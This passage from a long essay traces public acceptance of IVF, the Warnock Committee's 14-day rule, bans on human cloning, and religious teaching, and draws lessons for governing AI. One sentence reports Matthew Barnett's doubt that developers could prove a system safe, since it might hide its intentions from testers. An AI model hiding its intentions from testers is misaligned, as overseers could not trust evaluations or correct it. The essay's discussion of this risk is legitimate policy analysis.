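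Kass wrote that he could not tell whether he had softened out of greater understanding or callousness. He added in a footnote that a colleague who had read the new paper beside the old one told him the milder tone showed how people get used to their technological nightmares.

### The repugnance argument

In 1997, after the announcement of Dolly the sheep, Kass argued for a ban on human cloning in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1997). According to its longer version (Kass, 1998), the essay grew out of testimony to the national bioethics commission that March. Kass held that disgust is in some cases evidence. In a passage that became famous, quoted at length by Econlib (2009), he describes repugnance as "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples include incest between father and consenting daughter, sex with animals, mutilating a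 corpse and eating human flesh. Few people can fully justify their horror at these things, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the horror suspect.

He had tried a version of this argument in 1979. He imagined that human embryos turned out to be a delicacy, like caviar. People would recoil from eating them, he argued, so they must think an embryo is more than meat. But he also noticed that nobody holds a funeral after an early miscarriage, so they must think it is less than a child. He used feelings on both sides to place the embryo between the two, but in 1997 he gave far more weight to one feeling.

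Critics soon renamed the argument "the yuck factor". BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* describes critics who say that disgust evolved to protect people from things like spiders and excrement, and is no basis for public policy. There is also a historical objection, which is that within living memory many white Americans felt disgust at marriages between black and white people, and said so with complete confidence.

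Kass anticipated this. He conceded that revulsion is not itself an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, though he added that the change was not always an improvement. He also gave reasons to oppose cloning, and Pecorino (2002), in *Reproduction*, reproduces an outline of three: it would confuse the cloned person's sense of identity, turn procreation into manufacture, and encourage parents to see children as property.

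This makes his position more defensible and the disgust less important. If disgust was a good guide on incest and a bad one on interracial marriage, people need some other test to tell the two apart, and their judgment then depends mostly on that test. Disgust is also less important in his examples of rape and murder, because these have victims and most people could say what is wrong with them without mentioning how they feel. He can still make the modest claim that widespread revulsion is a reason to look for a harm before going ahead, and that failing to put the harm into words at once doesn't prove there is none.

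### Why acceptance doesn't settle it

Kass's essay quotes Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, as saying "man gets used to everything—the beast!" People can get used to something because they have learned that it is harmless or because they have stopped noticing the harm, and a poll records the same answer in both cases. People may also have changed the standard they would have judged it by. Kass complained that opinions about the family which nearly everyone had held 25 years earlier now required an apology.

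But anyone can say this about anything. An opponent of railways could claim that travellers have lost something and are too used to speed to miss it. The claim deserves more attention when the critic names the loss and it leaves some trace, as with Kass's worry about descent. He said in 1979 that children need to know whom they come from, and pointed to adopted children who were pressing for the names of their biological parents. Sweden now gives children conceived with donated eggs or sperm the right to learn who the donor was, according to Asplund, and Britain has a similar rule for children born through egg sharing. Both countries accept IVF but treat one of Kass's "soft" concerns as serious enough to write into law.

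### What the view predicts for AI

On this view, alarm about AI may fade while the loss that people feared continues. Bailey's view also implies that people will object less as they use AI more, so falling opposition in polls can't show which view is right. One would have to check whether people had lost what the critics said they would, such as the ability to make their own judgements or the willingness to put up with human company.

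Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, made an argument of this kind about computers two decades before Kass's essay. He had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that some uses of computers ought to disgust any civilised person, including putting a machine in a role that calls for respect, understanding and love. He objected to giving a machine such a role however well it performed, so improving chatbots doesn't answer his objection. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's writer on sex robots worried about the same kind of change.

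The consent argument applies less well to AI. Most of the people whom advanced AI might harm are alive now and can say whether they accept the risk, unlike the child Kass was defending, who did not yet exist. But his trap also applies to AI. If only deployment can fully reveal how dangerous a system is, a rule against deploying it until the danger is known would never let anyone deploy it.

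## The view that public institutions settle the question

Kass wanted a moratorium on IVF, while Edwards wanted to continue the work and have scientists help write the rules. The British government let the work continue but asked a committee with only one embryo researcher to propose the rules. People who credit public institutions with the acceptance of IVF usually mean this committee and the law that Parliament based on its report. They think most people can tolerate a technology they have doubts about if a body they trust has set limits on it.

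### The Warnock Committee

In the early 1980s Britain had a growing number of IVF babies and no law that dealt with embryos outside the body. *Infertility*, a chapter in a biography of Mary Warnock, describes how the Daily Mail offered to raise money for a research building but backed out when the moral argument became serious. In July 1982 the government asked Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, to lead an inquiry. As far as her biographer knows, the government considered nobody else.

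The sixteen members included two gynaecologists, a Catholic neurologist, a professor of theology, a lawyer, a social worker and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. Abortion was outside their remit, and Warnock wrote in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (1985) that discussing it would have wasted the little time they had. Leaving it out probably also made agreement easier.

Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, reviewed the evidence given to the committee. Nearly 300 organisations and specialists gave evidence, and the public sent 695 letters and submissions. The organisations disagreed about the embryo, and few of them argued in philosophical terms. The committee's report doesn't make clear how its members weighed the evidence. This is hard to check, because the government never published the evidence and the House of Commons Library has since mislaid most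 of it.

The committee certainly didn't decide by counting supporters and opponents. According to the British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*, an analysis of the committee's correspondence found fifty opponents of IVF, embryo research and surrogacy for every supporter. People who write to a committee are rarely typical, so the letters are poor evidence of what the public thought. But the members knew the letters were hostile and still recommended allowing research.

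They declined to say when life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* quotes them as writing that answers to that question are "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". They asked instead how it is right to treat a human embryo, and answered that it deserves some protection in law, because it could become a person, but not the absolute protection that a person has. People could accept this if they thought the embryo had a little moral status, or if they thought it had none but wanted to respect other people's feelings, but not if they thought it had the same status as a child.

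Hammond-Browning calls this approach utilitarian, meaning that the committee weighed good results against bad ones. That explains why the committee permitted embryo research better than it explains the 14-day limit. Weighing results hardly explains why research that is useful on day 14 should be a crime on day 15. For the limit, the committee relied on something closer to a shared feeling. In the foreword, which a minister read to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1984), the members wrote that people generally want "some barriers that are not to be crossed", even when they disagree about where to put them.

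### Why fourteen days

The committee settled on its limit at a meeting on 9 November 1983. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, describes how the committee chose the primitive streak as its marker, with McLaren supplying the biology. The streak is a line of cells that appears around the fifteenth day and shows where the body will form. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one particular individual. The brain and spinal cord begin to form later, so an embryo at this stage can't feel pain.

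Neither fact makes 14 days the only possible limit. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, and the American Ethics Advisory Board had proposed 14 in 1979 because an embryo finishes implanting in the womb at about that time. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) notes that the Warnock Committee did not believe an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14.

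Warnock chose a fixed number of days for a practical reason. In BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, she explains that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can check the date in a logbook even if embryologists disagree about whether the primitive streak has appeared.

The members agreed on 63 recommendations, according to Lord Ennals in the Lords debate, but they split over research and surrogacy. Three opposed all research on embryos. Four more opposed making embryos specially for research, so the committee approved that practice by only nine votes to seven. On surrogacy, the majority wanted to ban agencies and stop doctors from arranging it. Two members thought this too strict and wanted to allow licensed, non-profit arrangements.

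### From the report to the 1990 Act

In that debate Lord Winstanley, a doctor, warned that the technology was changing so fast that a law might be out of date before Parliament passed it. Opponents of embryo research acted before the government did. In February 1985 Enoch Powell, an MP and former health minister, introduced a bill to ban all experiments on IVF embryos, and the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. Hammond-Browning sees the vote as evidence that much of society, or at least its MPs, found Warnock's proposals abhorrent, but fewer than half of all MPs voted. Supporters of research then used parliamentary procedure to delay the bill until it ran out of time.

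In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The share of voting MPs who sided with the researchers had risen from 22% to 65% in five years, though many more MPs voted the second time. Hammond-Browning, drawing on a history by the sociologist Michael Mulkay, credits the scientists with staying united while their religious opponents divided. The scientists had formed a campaign group and set up a voluntary licensing scheme. Days before the vote, doctors in London also reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease, which gave the scientists a new benefit to point to.

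The Warnock committee did not settle the question in 1984. Its compromise lost its first test in Parliament and won the second only after a long political campaign. The committee's report may have mattered most because it gave the campaigners something definite to defend.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects clinics and research projects. The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) calls the Act the first law of its kind in the world, although the Australian state of Victoria had passed a law on IVF in 1984.

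Parliament has loosened the rules several times since. In 2001 it allowed embryonic stem cell research, in 2008 embryos mixing human and animal material, and in 2015 a technique that uses a donor's egg to avoid inherited mitochondrial disease. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, says the mixed embryos turned out to be a scientific dead end. In his 2024 speech *The Embryo and the Regulator*, he describes an "essential bargain" in which scientists may do their work if the state regulates it tightly. Nearly every change has allowed more, so opponents could call this history a slippery slope, but each change went through Parliament and embryo research never became unrestricted.

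### The pressure to move the limit

When Parliament adopted the 14-day rule, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for more than five or six days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint. She suggests it may have been only a symbolic way to tell the public that some things were off limits, when scientists could not do them anyway.

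In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos to about the 14-day limit and then destroyed them. The rule had begun to restrict what scientists could do, and calls to extend it soon followed. A Nuffield Council workshop in 2017 found no strong grounds for a review. The Health Council of the Netherlands supported 28 days in 2023, and the HFEA did the same a year later. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. Researchers would have to justify a limit for each project, and that limit would become a condition of the project's licence. Only Parliament can change the 14-day limit.

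The extra two weeks would let researchers watch the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, as it closes. Spina bifida results when the tube fails to close properly. Researchers also hope to learn more about miscarriage. The start of nervous system development, which was a reason to stop in 1984, is now one of the main reasons to continue. The idea of the embryo's special status has shifted similarly. Thompson reports the HFEA's view that, since research is lawful, it is ethical to learn as much as possible from each precious embryo.

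Smajdor points out that the public hears about these benefits from the scientists who would gain most from an extension. She thinks earlier promises about stem cell cures were exaggerated. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, answers that the Nuffield Council also consulted widely, including through a citizens' summit of 110 people. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, says 97% of public submissions to an HFEA consultation in 2023 opposed removing the limit. But organised opponents can produce a figure like that whatever other people think, so the summit is better evidence of public opinion than the submissions. Even so, after days of hearing from experts, the summit's participants are no longer typical of the public either.

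Scientists can now grow embryo models, structures made from stem cells that imitate an early embryo, and the 1990 Act doesn't clearly cover them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants the law to treat these models as separate from embryos and to forbid placing them in a womb. It warns that research on them has effectively stopped in Australia, where the law treats them as embryos.

If Parliament adopts 30 days, it will be replacing Warnock's limit only about ten years after scientists became able to exceed it. But it will still be using her procedure, in which an outside body takes evidence and proposes a limit for Parliament to vote on.

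### The United States without a settlement

The United States had an official answer first, in 1979, when its Ethics Advisory Board cautiously supported embryo research with the same 14-day limit and found IVF acceptable for married couples. Under federal rules, the government could fund IVF research only after such a board had reviewed it. The health department never acted on the report, and the board ceased to exist in 1980. No later administration appointed another, so for over a decade no project could qualify for federal funding, even though nobody had voted for a ban.

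Congress removed this obstacle in 1993. The following year an expert panel supported research within the 14-day limit, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* recounts. But since 1996 Congress has attached a clause to the annual budget forbidding federal money for research that destroys embryos. The clause doesn't apply to private money, which James Thomson used to isolate embryonic stem cells in Wisconsin in 1998.

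His discovery raised a new question about whether the government could pay for work on cells if somebody else had destroyed the embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush said it could, but only for cell lines that already existed. (A line is a stock of cells descended from one embryo.) Those embryos were already dead, and he did not want federal money to encourage anyone to destroy more. Only about 20 of the lines proved usable. Bush later vetoed two bills that would have allowed funding for newer lines.

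President Obama removed the cut-off date in March 2009 by executive order. The NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, then began to approve new lines from surplus IVF embryos that patients had donated. Researchers still could not use federal money to make a line by destroying an embryo.

The policy shifted again in January 2026, when the NIH stopped funding research on fetal tissue from elective abortions, as Seger (2026) reports in *Washington Update*. The next day the NIH paused its review of new embryonic stem cell lines and asked the public whether other methods could replace them. Scientists may keep using the lines the NIH has already approved, according to HHS's *NIH proposes embryonic stem cell research shift* (2026). Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) reports that there are 503 approved lines,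 and that in April the International Society for Stem Cell Research asked the NIH to lift the pause because it could disrupt clinical research.

These arguments were about public money. Private clinics remained largely unrestricted, which the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *The Treatment of Human Embryos Created through IVF* criticises from an anti-abortion standpoint. American scientists with federal grants could therefore do less with embryos than British scientists could, although American clinics could do more than British ones.

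### Why the British settlement lasted

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, thinks the explanation is more fundamental than one good committee. In *Borderlands of Life*, she and Metzler compare how Britain, Germany and the United States dealt with IVF embryos over 25 years. For each country, they ask whether the embryo has a claim to the state's protection, as a citizen does, and who should oversee its treatment. They trace the different answers to each country's basic understanding of what the state owes to human life.

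Germany's constitution begins with human dignity, and in 1990 its parliament made it a crime to use an embryo for anything except starting a pregnancy. Americans treated IVF as a private choice and fought over whether taxpayers should fund embryo research. The British expected experienced people in public service to look at the facts and set sensible limits, and many accepted those limits because of who had set them.

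Explanations based on national culture are easy to fit to events afterwards. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) makes this one more convincing by finding consistent differences between the same three countries over abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops. Yet British trust in public bodies has limits. In the late 1990s the public turned against genetically modified food despite official reassurance, a few years after ministers had wrongly told people that beef from herds with BSE was safe.

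Sarah Franklin, a Cambridge sociologist, puts more weight on how Warnock and McLaren worked. In *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, Franklin and Jackson (2024) argue that the rule spread around the world because it took account of what people would accept as well as of the biology. In a talk reported in Progress Educational Trust's *Event review*, Franklin also said that people seem willing to accept controversial embryo research because it has involved so much consultation. If she is right, the process is part of what the public approves of.

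None of this explains why people accepted IVF itself. Most Americans in Gallup's poll favoured it in August 1978, before the Ethics Advisory Board had reported. About three-quarters of Australians approved of it by 1981, before any Australian state had a law on it. Americans still approve of it, though the federal government hardly regulates it. A British committee can't have caused approval in either country, and Britons would probably have accepted IVF without one.

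The effect of a public institution is easier to see in embryo research, where the benefits were distant and no baby was born to change people's minds. British scientists have known since 1990 what they may do, while American policy has changed with the president. British clinics also know what the law says about a frozen embryo, whereas Alabama's clinics had to learn it from the 2024 court ruling, and several stopped treating patients. But a public institution can settle a question without making the technology any more acceptable. Germany's 1990 law also brought stability, and it banned the research that Britain allowed.

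### Harding's case for a Warnock Committee for AI

Verity Harding wants governments to learn from Warnock in dealing with AI. Harding was head of policy at Google DeepMind and before that advised Britain's deputy prime minister. She makes the argument in her book *AI Needs You* (2024) and summarised it in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*.

Harding starts from the claim that politics shapes what a technology becomes, so citizens can influence AI as they influenced earlier inventions. Her example is IVF. After Louise Brown's birth, people were excited but also afraid that scientists would go too far. The government turned to a philosopher and a mixed committee, who consulted widely, rather than banning the work or leaving it to the scientists. The committee gave up trying to agree on what an embryo is and looked for a limit that most people could accept. Parliament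 eventually put that limit into law, with a regulator to enforce it. She thinks this reassured the public and gave researchers the security to continue their work, and that British science did well as a result. She concludes that firm limits can help a technology to develop, and that people outside the industry should help to set them for AI.

The claim that limits helped British science is the hardest to establish. Britain did become a leading country for embryo research, but Thomson worked in the United States, which had no such settlement, and Yamanaka worked in Japan. Harding's history shows that strict limits are compatible with good science, which counts against the claim that regulation stops innovation, but it doesn't show that the limits caused the success. And if Jasanoff is right about national habits, another country could copy the committee without gaining the trust.

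Two reviewers doubt that AI can be governed this way, though both were discussing another of Harding's examples, the 1967 treaty on outer space. Exeter Cathedral's *Book Review* objects that technology companies are driving AI and that states can't keep up with them. The Morning Star reviewer thinks the international order is more chaotic than it was in the 1960s, when only two powers could reach space.

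The point about companies is a weaker objection to the IVF example than it looks. Steptoe and Edwards opened a private clinic in 1980 after failing to get public money, and the HFEA has regulated private clinics since it was set up. But the companies building advanced AI are far richer, and a government may fear losing them.

A bigger difference is that AI crosses borders more easily than IVF. IVF takes place in clinics, which inspectors can visit. Some British patients travel abroad for treatment that is illegal at home, but the law still applies to clinics in Britain. A company can supply an AI system to British users from almost anywhere, and a dangerous system could harm people in countries whose regulators had no say over it. National limits on AI would therefore protect people much less than limits on IVF do, unless the main AI-producing countries adopted similar ones.

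Warnock also had time because embryo culture improved slowly, although Lord Winstanley had reasonably feared in 1984 that events would overtake the law. The Act came eight years after the committee was appointed, and another 26 years passed before anyone could grow an embryo to the limit. AI improves much faster, so a committee that took eight years would be making rules for systems that nobody used any more.

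It would also need something measurable to base a limit on. A 14-day limit on embryo research applies to much the same stage of development now as it did in 1984. Some AI laws use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which a regulator can check much as an HFEA inspector checks a date. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so a threshold that covers only the most powerful systems one year will not cover equally powerful ones later.

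## The view that some refusals last

The Warnock Committee recommended allowing embryo research within a limit. Governments have not made a similar compromise on human reproductive cloning, and most Americans still tell Gallup that cloning humans is morally wrong. Cloning is the main example supporting the view that some refusals last, and some writers on AI cite it as evidence that people can decide not to build a technology.

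### From Dolly to the false claims

News of Dolly leaked on 23 February 1997, and discussion turned at once to cloned humans. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, recalls talk of designer babies and armies of cloned slaves. President Bill Clinton called human cloning "morally unacceptable", according to *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*, and barred federal money for it. Britain's HFEA soon announced that it would not license any treatment using the technique.

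Clinton also sought advice from the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, the panel to which Kass had testified. It reported later in 1997 that nobody should try to create a child this way, because the technique was not yet safe for humans. The members could all agree on that objection, but it did not settle what to do if cloning became safe.

*Good-bye Dolly*, a column in MIT Technology Review written before the commission reported, argued against a ban on cloning. The columnist had once urged the American government to stay out of IVF research and now regretted it, because the work had moved into private clinics with almost no regulation. The columnist thought a ban would push cloning work out of public view too.

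Several people soon said they would clone a human. Richard Seed, a physicist, announced plans but seems to have done nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started cloned pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had told them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid. It ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, stopped it. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. By 2004 it claimed to have produced fourteen clones, but it never allowed independent tests.

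These claims were implausible, since experienced researchers could not then keep a cloned human embryo alive for even five or six days. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk said in 2004 that he had done it, but his results were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon succeeded in 2013, after years of work on monkeys. In January 2018 a Chinese team reported that about 80 cloned embryos had produced two live monkeys. Greely wrote in 2020 that, as far as he could tell, nobody had put a cloned human embryo into a womb. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) still finds no scientific evidence of a cloned human birth.

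### What the law forbids

Almost everyone in the United States Congress opposed cloning babies, but Congress never managed to ban it. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, which favours banning research cloning as well, traces the failure to a dispute over embryos. Republicans generally wanted to outlaw cloning for both research and reproduction, while Democrats generally wanted to outlaw only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb. Opponents called the Democratic bills "clone-and-kill" because they would have let researchers make cloned embryos but then only freeze or destroy them.

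In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban the creation of any cloned embryo, and it passed the bill again in 2003. The Senate never voted on either version. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204. The FDA had already claimed authority over human cloning in a 1998 letter. It told researchers that they would need its permission to clone a person and that it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. By 2015 seven states had banned all human cloning and ten had banned only reproductive cloning. More than half had no law on cloning, including Oregon, where Mitalipov worked.

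Governments had the same argument at the United Nations for four years before giving up on a binding treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain had outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001 but voted against the declaration to protect research cloning. The divided vote is therefore weak evidence of how governments viewed cloned babies.

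Countries were much closer on reproductive cloning. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed the rules in thirty countries and found none that had chosen to permit it, though up to thirteen might have allowed research cloning. But some countries, such as Thailand and Luxembourg, had no rules on either, which usually made reproductive cloning technically legal. Greely wrote in 2020 that many countries had never banned it and that the laws had changed little in two decades. Lin's claim that human reproductive cloning "remains globally banned or restricted" is therefore true of what clinics do but overstates the legal restrictions.

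Existing bans may also miss newer methods. Julian Koplin, an Australian bioethicist, discusses one in a talk, *Exhuming Dolly's corpse*. If scientists could turn a skin cell into an embryo model and bring it to term, the child would be a genetic copy of whoever supplied the cell. Laws in several American states define cloning as moving a nucleus into an egg, which this method doesn't involve. The New Atlantis praises Canada's law because it forbids making a clone "by using any technique", but Koplin thinks even that law has a gap, since it defines a clone as the product of reproductive material or an existing embryo. Britain's law forbids placing any "embryo" in a woman except one made from egg and sperm. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* points out that this rule doesn't cover a model that isn't legally an embryo. No responsible doctor would attempt the transfer now, because nobody knows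 what it would do to the woman or to any child.

### How writers on AI use the case

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists human cloning among the valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics. She argues against the belief that anything profitable is bound to be built. She notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement. She guesses that people make real choices about technology against "economic forces that are feebler than commonly thought".

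*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) also cites cloning, as a reason to think people might deliberately slow AI. It lists "human cloning since the 1990s" among technologies that people invented but never deployed. That makes the refusal look older than it is, because nobody could make a viable cloned human embryo until 2013, sixteen years after Dolly.

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and the governance of AI, has collected a much wider set of abandoned technologies, most of them military or industrial. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, a Soviet computer network and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because unbuilt technologies leave few traces and it is easy to assume afterwards that an abandoned project would never have worked. He doesn't conclude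 that governments should now restrain AI, and he warns that some conditions that helped restraint in the past are weaker for AI, such as a long development path with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion.

Matthew Barnett, who opposes a long halt to AI, uses cloning as a warning. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he divides moratoriums into those that end quickly and those that become indefinite bans. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. But a 1958 pause in above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty, and he sees no sign that governments will lift their bans on human cloning. He put the chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end will delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%.

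Russia's cloning law followed this path, with an interruption. A temporary ban from 2002 expired in June 2007, according to The Moscow Times' *Human cloning ban extended*. RIA Novosti's *Russia extends human cloning ban* (2009) quotes the health minister as promising five more years of the ban. But the law President Medvedev signed in 2010 had no end date and applies until the state decides how to regulate cloning, according to JURIST's *Russia president signs bill extending human cloning ban* (2010).

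Barnett expects a temporary halt to AI to turn into a lasting one even more easily. He doubts that companies required to prove a system safe could do so within decades, because the system might hide its intentions from testers. He also thinks that maintaining a ban for long enough would probably require a worldwide police state, since computing keeps getting cheaper and any country that broke the ban could become very rich.

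### Did refusing cloning cost anything?

A reader of Barnett's essay replied that a strong taboo could hold AI back without a police state, and asked how many human clones had ever been born. Barnett granted that a taboo might work for decades but thought it unlikely. Several well-funded companies were trying hard to build human-level AI, and he doubted that this had ever been true of cloning. He guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training a human-level AI might eventually cost about one million, and anyone who had the result could copy it. He also thought the payoff from AI would be larger and come sooner than the payoff from cloning.

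Human cloning seems to have had very little commercial appeal. Infertile couples could already use IVF, with donor eggs or sperm if necessary. Bereaved parents would get a baby with their dead child's genes, not the child they had lost. *The reproductive technology advances no one asked for*, an article in The Scientist by a physician and a bioethicist, argues that no medical need justifies developing cloning for reproduction. Armies had no use for it either, because a cloned soldier would start as a baby and take as long to raise as anyone else. A country that refused to clone people therefore gave its rivals no advantage. Even the medical case for research cloning weakened once reprogrammed stem cells were available.

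The results in animals were also bad. Dolly's makers failed about 250 times before they succeeded. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* describes frequent miscarriages in cloned animals, many due to placental defects, and medical problems later in fetal development. A clinic that offered cloning to patients could expect dead or disabled babies. Koplin says there is no serious political movement for something "unsafe and unpopular" that meets no urgent need. Grace herself remarks that the whole world avoids eating sand, because hardly anyone would gain by it. Cloning may be closer to eating sand than to the profitable technologies on her list.

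AI Impacts applies a stricter standard in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, names three cases that its researchers have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It lists the genetic engineering of humans among the plausible cases still to be checked, but human cloning is in neither group. Nuclear power is better evidence than cloning that a costly refusal can last, because some countries have given up billions of dollars a year by restricting it.

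But the ban may itself have kept demand and investment low. Rick Korzekwa describes how this can happen in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). Nuclear plants got cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest slowed construction from around 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely, which made nuclear power even less attractive. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but also prevent the experiments that might show it. In its letter on cloning, the FDA likewise refused permission because of safety questions that researchers could not fully answer without it. Investors had no reason to pay for improvements that no clinic could sell, and patients don't usually ask for treatments that don't exist.

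This explains the lack of investment better than it explains the poor safety. Researchers remained free to clone animals, and most of the safety problems appeared in that work. Mitalipov's team used more than 15,000 monkey eggs, and between 1991 and 2004 the American government made over three dozen grants for cloning-related work on primates. Companies have cloned dogs, livestock and polo ponies for years. Even after all this practice, about one monkey embryo in forty produced a live birth in the 2018 experiment.

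The lack of enthusiasm also came before most of the bans. In 1997, when no American law prohibited human cloning, the MIT Technology Review columnist observed that few people could think of good reasons to do it. Yet Greely calls the silence since 2013 "a real mystery". Nobody announces plans to clone someone now that a method exists, although people without one kept doing so in the years after Dolly. The technique has also improved, some countries still have no ban, and there are more billionaires than ever who might want a copy of themselves. Darnovsky (2018), in *First monkeys, and then us?*, gives earlier failures to clone primates as one reason the controversy faded, and expected the cloned monkeys reported in 2018 to revive it.

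For almost three years after its ban lapsed, Russia had no specific ban on human cloning, and a deputy health minister warned that foreign scientists might come to clone people. No cloned child is known to have resulted, but this proves little, because nobody anywhere could make a viable cloned human embryo at the time.

A safer cloning technique would provide better evidence. If cloning in monkeys became about as safe as IVF and still no clinic, patient group or investor showed interest, even in countries without a ban, low demand would be the likely explanation. If they began pressing for permission, the ban had probably been suppressing demand. Koplin thinks embryo models might eventually be safer and more efficient than the method used to create Dolly, so this test may happen. Researchers could also ask infertile patients and bereaved parents, anonymously, whether they would pay for a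 safe version. Opinion polls don't measure this demand, because many people may want to buy a technology that most people condemn.

Koplin notes that Australians travel abroad for surrogacy and sex selection to avoid restrictions at home, so a ban doesn't necessarily destroy demand. If many people wanted clones, a clinic somewhere would probably at least be advertising cloning. The apparent absence of such clinics favours the low-demand explanation, though less strongly than it would if cloning worked well enough to sell.

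A magazine investigation may be a sign of hidden demand. According to Futurism's *Meat Space*, it reported that R3 Bio, a start-up with billionaire backing, secretly hoped to create "brainless clones" as a source of replacement bodies. The company calls any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", according to Silicon Canals. Even if the report is right, the customers would want new bodies rather than children, so they would not be the market lawmakers had in mind in 1997.

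### Refusing some AI while using the rest

IVF and cloning both depend on skill in handling human eggs, as Watson warned in 1971, yet people accepted IVF and refused cloning. On this view, people might likewise use AI every day at work and at home and still refuse particular uses of it, or refuse to let anyone build superintelligence. Growing use would then be poor evidence that these refusals were weakening.

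Campaigners against superintelligence want this division. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes to stop developing systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but to keep building AI tools that don't combine all three. He cites bioengineering humans as one of the things people have decided not to do. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) names human cloning, alongside chemical and biological weapons, as a working example of a red line. It also cautions that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading, and that the law can't easily define when a machine is like a human mind. The gaps in the cloning laws suggest how such a definition could fail. A ban that described today's training methods might not cover a superintelligence built another way.

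A refusal of superintelligence would also have to withstand much stronger commercial pressure than the refusal of cloning has faced. It might have to be more complete, too. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the taboo on editing the genes of human embryos, and three children were born. A court sent him to prison for three years, and other scientists did not rush to copy him. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case stopping almost everyone would not be enough.

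## How far religious teaching moved

Pope Pius XII condemned IVF in 1956, 22 years before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born, and the Catholic Church still condemns it. Most other religious authorities have also kept their original position, which was often to accept IVF. Among those that changed, the Church of England became more permissive, coming to accept donated eggs and sperm, while the Southern Baptists became more restrictive, voting against common IVF practice for the first time in 2024.

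### Catholic teaching since 1949

Catholic teaching on IVF began with artificial insemination. Pius XII (1949), in *The Holy Father Condemns Artificial Insemination*, told a meeting of Catholic doctors that artificial insemination was immoral outside marriage, and also within marriage if the sperm came from a donor. Even with the husband's sperm, he said, the practice "must be utterly rejected". He did not object to it for being new, and he allowed techniques that only helped intercourse lead to conception.

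Seven years later, Pius XII applied this reasoning to IVF in an address to a congress of fertility specialists in Naples, *Discours du Pape Pie XII aux participants au deuxième congrès mondial* (1956). He gave IVF one sentence, calling attempts at it immoral and absolutely illicit. He argued that nobody may separate the conception of a child from the sexual union of husband and wife, and that marriage gives a couple the right to sexual acts that can produce a child, but no right to the child. He did not mention embryos that might die. Edwards's first success with human eggs was still 13 years away, so the pope was condemning IVF before any clinic offered it.

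When Louise Brown was born, Catholic leaders had nothing more recent on IVF than this ruling. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* quotes Thomas Kelly, general secretary of the American bishops' conference, as saying that the ability to alter conception did not give science the moral right to do so. Albino Luciani, the Patriarch of Venice, sounded warmer. In an interview, he sent the baby his best wishes and said he had no right to condemn her parents, who might even have great merit before God if they had acted in good faith.

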